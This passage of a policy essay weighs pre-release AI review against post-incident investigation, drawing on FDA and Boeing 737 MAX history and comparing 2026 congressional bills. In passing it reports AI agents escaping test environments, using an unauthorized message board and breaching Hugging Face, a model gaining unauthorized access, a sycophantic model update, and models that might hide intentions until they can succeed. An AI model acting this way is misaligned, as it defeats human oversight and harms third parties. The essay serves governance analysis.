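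F matters most if an agency refuses every model it is unsure about, as Hassett's phrase "proven safe" would seem to require. Suppose this policy catches 90% of flawed models but also refuses a third of the good ones, at a loss of $30 billion each. F would be about $10 billion, and the break-even harm would be about $660 billion. The stricter review catches more flaws but is justified only if the danger is much larger.

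### What the model leaves out

The formula's most important omission is what people learn from one model that helps them with the next. For example, investigating a small failure might prevent a large one years later.

Gans (2024) studies how quickly society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. If regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use the technology, faster adoption generally looks better because they find problems sooner. The argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume society learns over time but find that adoption should start slowly and then accelerate. In their model, if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, adoption should be slower for a technology that improves faster.

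Which oversight model fits AI better depends on the harm. Developers could test in a laboratory whether an AI system helps with biological weapons, and nobody should want to learn this from real use. Distorted beliefs that build up over long conversations are much harder to find without real users.

The value of learning from ordinary use is a weaker argument against a short review than against a long one. If an agency approves a model after two months, people learn those lessons two months later, and they also learn something from the review. The loss is serious if the agency takes years or refuses most models, because then there is little use to learn from.

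In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model learning both before and after release. The best policy sets two thresholds for how likely a product is to be safe, one for putting it on sale and another for withdrawing it if later evidence is unfavorable. They find that approval should be lenient for products whose benefits go largely to people other than the maker, because a strict standard would discourage companies from doing the research. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study the case in which new information arrives only after an activity starts, when undoing it is expensive.

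The formula also treats p as fixed, although companies can lower it by looking for flaws. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a company that can spend its resources on either developing a product or investigating its harms, and a regulator that can act only after release. If the regulator fines proven harm but leaves a product on sale when the harm is unknown, the company has no reason to investigate. A possible ban without proof of harm can give the company a reason, as long as it can still make some profit after paying the fines for a known harm. They mention an OpenAI team on long-term risks that was promised 20% of the company's computing power, did not get it, and was later disbanded.

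Relying on investigation alone could therefore make serious flaws more common. But Figueroa and colleagues mainly consider products, such as asbestos, that are hard to modify once people discover the harm. A developer can often fix a hosted model, so discovering a flaw early costs the company less.

### What slow drug approval has cost

Drug regulation offers the best evidence on the downsides of delay. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and in 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required them to prove that it also worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical compounds reaching American patients fell from about 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. A statistical model based on the years before the law predicted about 41 a year without it.

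Peltzman estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs would have. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* gives Peltzman's figures in dollars. Patients saved roughly $100 million a year by not buying drugs that did not work, but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

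Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole unexplained fall. Researchers might already have made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors, and advances in toxicology might have made testing more expensive without any new law.

To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which began safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. They found that the 1963 change had no statistically significant effect on the productivity of British drug research, in sharp contrast to the American experience after 1962.

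This suggests that proving a benefit may cost much more than a basic safety review. If so, a license for AI that covered only catastrophic risks might cost less than Peltzman's figures imply, while the AI Now Institute's proposal to require evidence of benefit would cost more. The British comparison used only 11 years of data, though, so it could have missed a real effect.

Critics of the FDA often point to beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that propranolol reached Americans three years after Europeans, and that experts estimate the deaths from delays to such drugs at thousands a year. According to Seidman, the FDA approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, partly because one official who distrusted the drug companies could block them. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain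 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious.

Delays in drug approval sometimes protected patients. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Peltzman named practolol as a drug that Britons could get and Americans could not. Its maker withdrew the tablets a few years later because they had damaged some patients' eyes.

Better evidence comes from the company fees that have paid for extra FDA reviewers since 1992. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, find that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fees. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that quicker access was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" for the years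 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons is about 56,000.

The gain is more than three times the loss even at the low end, but the loss excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale. An AI agency could similarly reduce T by hiring enough testers, without accepting weaker evidence.

Much of the delay for drugs comes from the trials. The essay against an FDA for AI uses the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug as a hypothetical timeline for models that last 10 to 15 months. But those years include discovery and human trials, and the FDA aims to finish its own review in under a year. Carpenter and Ezell make the same distinction, noting that the experiments cost companies more than the agency's decision does. AI tests can be much faster than trials that follow patients for years, so the comparison greatly overstates the likely delay.

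Regulators may still take longer than the evidence requires. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) shows that an official who expects others to judge a decision with hindsight may delay approval even when no new information is coming. In the 1970s, according to Seidman, the FDA's commissioner could not find a single congressional hearing about the agency's failure to approve a drug, but hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. An AI agency would probably face the same imbalance, because reporters can interview the victims of a harmful model, but people who would have benefited from a delayed model seldom know it.

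### Stricter approval for some uses

The right balance between the two errors also depends on how badly people need the product. The FDA usually accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what chance would minimize the total harm from approving useless drugs, which may have side effects, and rejecting useful ones. Their working paper became Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019).

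| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug (2015 estimates) |
| --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| High blood pressure affecting the heart | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

Someone dying of pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a drug that may not work. Prostate cancer is usually less deadly, so side effects matter more, and the usual 2.5% significance threshold is slightly too loose when the harm of delay is weighed against the harm of approving an ineffective drug. This calculation also favors larger trials when more patients will take the drug. By the same reasoning, an AI model with a billion users should be tested more than one with a thousand.

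An agency could be more lenient about an AI tool that helps doctors treat a fatal disease than about one that writes advertisements, but setting a single standard for a general-purpose model that does both would be much harder. A pancreatic cancer patient who takes a risky drug also gets its possible benefit. If a frontier model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients are harmed whether or not they ever used the model. The agency therefore has reason to be stricter about dangers to people who don't use a model, even when its users want it badly.

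### If the first catastrophe is too large

The strongest argument against waiting for failures is that the first severe one may leave nobody able to learn from it, or cause damage that no later rule can repair. Investigation would then have no value for the future, and c would be 100%.

Figueroa and colleagues would let regulators ban a product without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large. They cite the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment that a "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. Such bans can be wise, as with thalidomide and ozone-damaging chemicals, or wasteful, as Figueroa and colleagues suggest the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners was.

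If the possible harm were unlimited, even a tiny chance of it would justify any delay, so the argument for delay needs some limit. It is more convincing for a specific danger, such as a model that could help someone release a new disease, than for AI in general. Requiring approval also helps only if the review can find the danger. If it has no chance of doing so, the expected benefit of review is zero for any finite harm, and the remaining choices are to accept the risk or forbid the model without knowing whether it is dangerous.

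Supporters of investigation can reply that near misses usually come before major harm. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". The breach was serious, but the immediate damage was limited.

Near misses help prevent disasters only if people act on the warnings. Suppose that one serious failure in ten is a disaster and the rest are near misses. If each near miss has a 50% chance of prompting a lasting fix, the chance that a disaster comes before the fix is about 18%. If each has only a 10% chance, the chance of a disaster coming first rises to about 53%.

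Early warnings don't always prevent harm. OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorized message board about six weeks before the breach, and warnings at Washington's airport continued for more than a decade. Some lawmakers have also made warnings easier to hide. Booth quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as saying the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. The governor signed a weaker version after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

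Some dangers might also give no warning. A criminal's attack may go unnoticed until it succeeds, and a model that hid its intentions until it could succeed would not make the usual series of clumsy attempts first. The argument that warnings will come first applies much better to careless agents, which have already given several.

### Harm before release

The formula assumes that harm starts when the public gets the model, but the breakouts of 2026 happened before release. The Hugging Face breach involved mainly an unreleased model, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that OpenAI had turned off its safeguards for the test. Booth reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after the model escaped its restricted environment. In April, Anthropic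 disclosed that a copy of Mythos running inside the company had gained unauthorized access, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers.

Developers run their strongest models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored what agents did on its internal coding platform. But models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

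If half the harm would come before release, a review at release could prevent only the other half, and the break-even figure in the first row would double to $400 billion. The review might even increase the danger, because the company could keep using the model internally during the two months it waited for a decision.

The FDA did not approve thalidomide in the early 1960s, because a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, judged the evidence inadequate. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, the manufacturer distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took tablets from American sources. In 1962 Congress responded by regulating drug testing as well as sales.

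Booth reports that no law governs the security of internal AI deployments. A similar change for AI would require developers to show how they will contain and monitor a highly capable agent before they test it or use it internally. One approved plan could cover many tests, so T might be close to zero for most of them.

The review might also be more reliable than one at release, because inspectors can check a test environment more easily than they can predict everything a model might do. OpenAI's environment let agents reach a service for downloading software. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that this connection meant the environment was not truly sealed off. Inspectors could have found the connection without knowing how the model would behave, though they might have missed the unknown software flaw that the agents used to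 get through it.

Containment may get harder as models improve. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for policies to prepare for human-level AI, told Booth that even the best practices might not be good enough. An investigation board would need authority to investigate failures inside companies. If it could act only after an agent harmed an outsider, it could not have investigated the message board in May, when OpenAI still had time to prevent the breach.

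## Stopping a model in use, and combining the two regimes

An investigation board could have warned the public about OpenAI's agents in May 2026, but it could not have ordered the company to stop its tests. In aviation and medicine, a regulator has that power. The FAA can ground every aircraft of one type with an emergency order, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval. Withdrawal usually requires notice and a hearing, which helps explain why the drug Makena stayed on sale for more than two years after the FDA's drug center proposed removing it.

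The law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health. Secretaries have almost never used this power. The standard example is the 1977 suspension of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. Even then, doctors got 90 days to move their patients to other treatments.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

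The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had larger engines than older 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like them. MCAS could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During flight testing, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The company assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within seconds.

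On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX gave false readings, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators, with help from the NTSB, had the flight data recorder within days. Their preliminary report a month later showed that the aircraft had automatically pushed its nose down more than 20 times.

The FAA had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software unchanged. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

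China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. On March 12, the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it. The agency grounded the aircraft on March 13, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two flights, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

Certification had missed the flaw, but investigators had found strong evidence of it more than three months before the second crash. The FAA had the power to act on that evidence but chose to issue a warning. It relied on pilots to cope with the malfunction, much as it had when it certified the aircraft. In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers reexamine such assumptions.

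The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when it grounded 171 MAX 9s the day after one lost a door plug, before anyone had established the cause.

### What stopping means for AI

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch off customers' access within minutes. It can also remove one tool, block one group of users, or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. If cloud companies also offer the model, each of them has to act too.

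A sudden shutdown can itself cause harm. An agent might be halfway through moving a hospital's records, and a business might have no substitute ready. A shutdown order should therefore specify which uses must end immediately and which may wind down, unless the danger is too urgent to allow exceptions.

Internal use is harder to check. Unless inspectors can read a company's records, outsiders can't tell whether it has halted training, closed a test or stopped its engineers from using a model. The conditions for restarting matter as much as the halt. OpenAI stopped its tests on July 5, 2026, and resumed them two days later on its own judgment. A regulator could have required OpenAI to show first that the agents could no longer reach the internet.

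Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. A government can order the developer to remove the official copy and ask websites to delete other copies, which slows the spread. It can also warn the likely targets of attacks and help them repair their systems.

Few governments have a clear legal power to stop a frontier model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

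### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in California's SB 53, this means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

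The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which may be a weaker requirement than the word "imminent" suggests. A catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, so the Secretary could argue that the chance exists now even if the harm is a year away. A company would reply that the harm itself has to be close. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, because the answer determines whether the Secretary can use the power against a dangerous model or only in an unfolding emergency.

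| | Provisional order | Final order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | Up to 90 days, renewable with a new finding each time |
| How a company can contest it | A hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary has to justify the order | A suit in federal court in Washington |

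The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this if the danger were too imminent. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

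No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales to a poorly supported order without ever getting an ordinary court hearing. The bill limits this somewhat by barring a second provisional order on the same facts.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who did so willfully could also face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

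An order could be limited to certain customers, uses or means of access, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but let its cars stay on city streets. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would stop a developer from avoiding the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it probably wouldn't cover someone independently running a downloaded copy.

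The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, singles out the emergency power as unique. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) says the bill's broader purpose is to set a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules.

### Nobody has to act on a report

The bill would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, but would not require the Secretary to act on them. The Under Secretary who received the reports would have no stated duty to pass on a serious one. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before ordering a suspension, but could ignore the advice.

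Only the licensed outside organizations that assess the largest developers would be required to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, and they would have 72 hours after finding one to do so. Smaller frontier developers would also be subject to emergency orders, but no such organization would be monitoring them. The Secretary could decline to act on a referral and would not have to explain why.

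The Under Secretary would also be busy. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's other tasks, including licensing the outside organizations, writing rules for their reports and reviewing which developers the law covers. A small office could easily miss an important report among routine ones.

The Hugging Face breach would have been a difficult case because the immediate damage was far below $1 billion. The Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could plausibly do much more damage. That argument would have been reasonable in July, after the agents had broken into a real company, but much weaker in May, when OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission but did not know of any serious harm. The bill is therefore better suited to preventing a repeat of an incident than to acting on the first warning.

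Congress could close part of this gap without forcing the Secretary to suspend anything. It could require the Under Secretary to forward the most serious reports within a day, and the Secretary to act or record a reason for not acting. If an investigation board existed, its urgent recommendations could trigger the same process.

A company also needs to be able to carry out an order. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill from Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill would make developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would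 have to report incidents. The bill would conflict with the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed both unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on these grounds.

Anthropic has proposed a narrower power to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the company's draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control, and only above similar thresholds for deaths and damage. Anthropic called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That criticism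 has some force, since a law that lists the only grounds for blocking a model rules out any others.

### Warner's two bills

Senator Warner's September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board. Despite its name, the board would be closer to a regulator than to the NTSB, because it would set binding standards and see models 45 days before release. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying.

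A 45-day wait is worth its cost if the harm would be more than $150 billion, by the cost formula used earlier. This assumes that delay costs $1 billion a month and that the wait has a 1% chance of preventing the harm. The wait is worthwhile only if the board has enough skilled staff to use the time.

Warner had introduced a different bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and operating details at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. That minimum is about $37 million a year, which a leading developer could afford.

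Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*, notes that the July bill combines mandatory testing with voluntary incident reporting. This could leave officials well informed about a model at release but poorly informed afterward. However, the text published by Senator Warner's office defines frontier models by the dangerous tasks they can do, or could do if modified, so it would cover a small but dangerous model that a computation threshold would miss.

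Examining a model early also does little if officials cannot act on what they find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group, would have to evaluate models but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the law's strictness would depend largely on CAISI's staffing.

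### The Senate draft and the House plans

In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

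A general duty of care can cover dangers that Congress did not think to list, but companies may not know what it requires until a regulator or court tells them. Overriding state laws would replace existing protections with a federal power of uncertain strength.

In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills under discussion in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and public release. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would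 be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies and compared the present moment with Congress's failure to regulate social media. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already handles new models.

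| Proposal | Check before release | Power to stop a model | Main backers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warner's September bill | A board sees models 45 days ahead | The board sets binding standards | Warner | Blocked in September; Warner still pursuing it |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Testing, but by whom was disputed | The government could block unsafe models | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | No text published when Reuters reported the terms in September |
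| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order a halt | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A license, using independent evaluators | No release without approval | Schiff | Introduced |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluators, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models | Trahan | New version, without Obernolte's formal support |
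| AI Kill Switch Act | Not its main purpose | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Lieu, Moran | Introduced in July |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills it has not passed by then will expire, and sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump can veto what it passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill with one Republican sponsor would need much more Republican support. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues from this divided control that lawmakers should choose lighter rules.

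### Release in stages

A government could approve a small release of a model, examine the results, and then decide whether to allow a larger one. This is a middle option between keeping the model off the market and letting everyone use it at once. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in 2019, when it published progressively larger versions of its GPT-2 model over nine months.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 10,000 users for 30 days, and each sends 20 requests a day. If none of the six million requests leads to a serious failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in two million, with 95% confidence. A second month with a million users could lower that limit to one in 200 million. At a billion requests a day, the limit would be 500 failures a day after the first stage and five after the second. These limits hold only if someone notices every failure and the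 early users resemble the later ones.

The conditions could become stricter as the possible harm grew. Before internal use, the developer would have to show that its test environment was closed and its logs were safe from tampering. Before a small public release, the model would have to pass tests for the worst known dangers, and the developer would have to show that it could roll the model back. Wider access, or permission for agents to make payments and change other people's software, would depend on the incident record from the earlier stages. If that record worsened, the regulator could return the model to the previous stage without banning it.

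This would give officials some of the evidence from real use that Altman described to the Senate in 2023, while limiting how many people an unknown flaw could hurt. Trump's June order is a loose, voluntary version of this, in which the government gets a model first, then trusted partners, then the public.

Staging would give the companies chosen for early access an advantage over their competitors, so the regulator should publish how it chooses them. A month-long stage is too short to reveal emotional dependence that builds up over a year. Staging also cannot limit the spread of an open-weight model, since anyone in the first group could copy it. A small trial is no protection against a model that can help one user make a biological weapon. Both kinds of model need a strict test before the first stage.

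### Who should investigate the regulator

A regulator that has approved a model has a reason to play down a failure, because admitting that the model was dangerous may mean admitting that the regulator's tests were poor. The 737 MAX shows how a regulator can do this without a cover-up, since the FAA could be slow to doubt an assumption it had already accepted.

Drug regulation has a similar problem. After Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, Graham told a Senate committee that the FDA office that approved drugs also decided what to do when they proved dangerous. Senators Chuck Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate center within the FDA for drugs already on sale. Congress gave the agency stronger powers in 2007 but left both jobs in the same center.

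The FRONTIER Act would create a similar conflict. The Under Secretary would license the outside organizations that assess developers, and would then judge whether an organization had missed a danger. The July text would also protect those organizations from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Because most lawsuits would be blocked, an independent investigation might be the only way for the public to learn that an assessment had been careless. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would also have a conflict after a failure. They would be important witnesses and should not be the ones explaining it.

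If the two bodies were separate, they would compete for the same few specialists, and developers would have to answer many of the same questions twice. The regulator might also put off a decision until the board had finished investigating. Congress could prevent that delay by making clear that a suspension does not have to wait for a finding on the cause.

The board could be much smaller than the regulator. The NTSB has about 400 employees, while the FAA has more than 40,000. An AI board could use the regulator's secure computers and borrow its specialists for particular cases, as long as nobody investigated a model they had helped approve. Britain has a similar arrangement for aviation, where accident investigators belong to the transport department but work separately from the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates airlines. An AI board would still need its own budget and the right to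 publish without the regulator's permission, because a regulator facing criticism could otherwise delay the report or withhold staff from the investigation.
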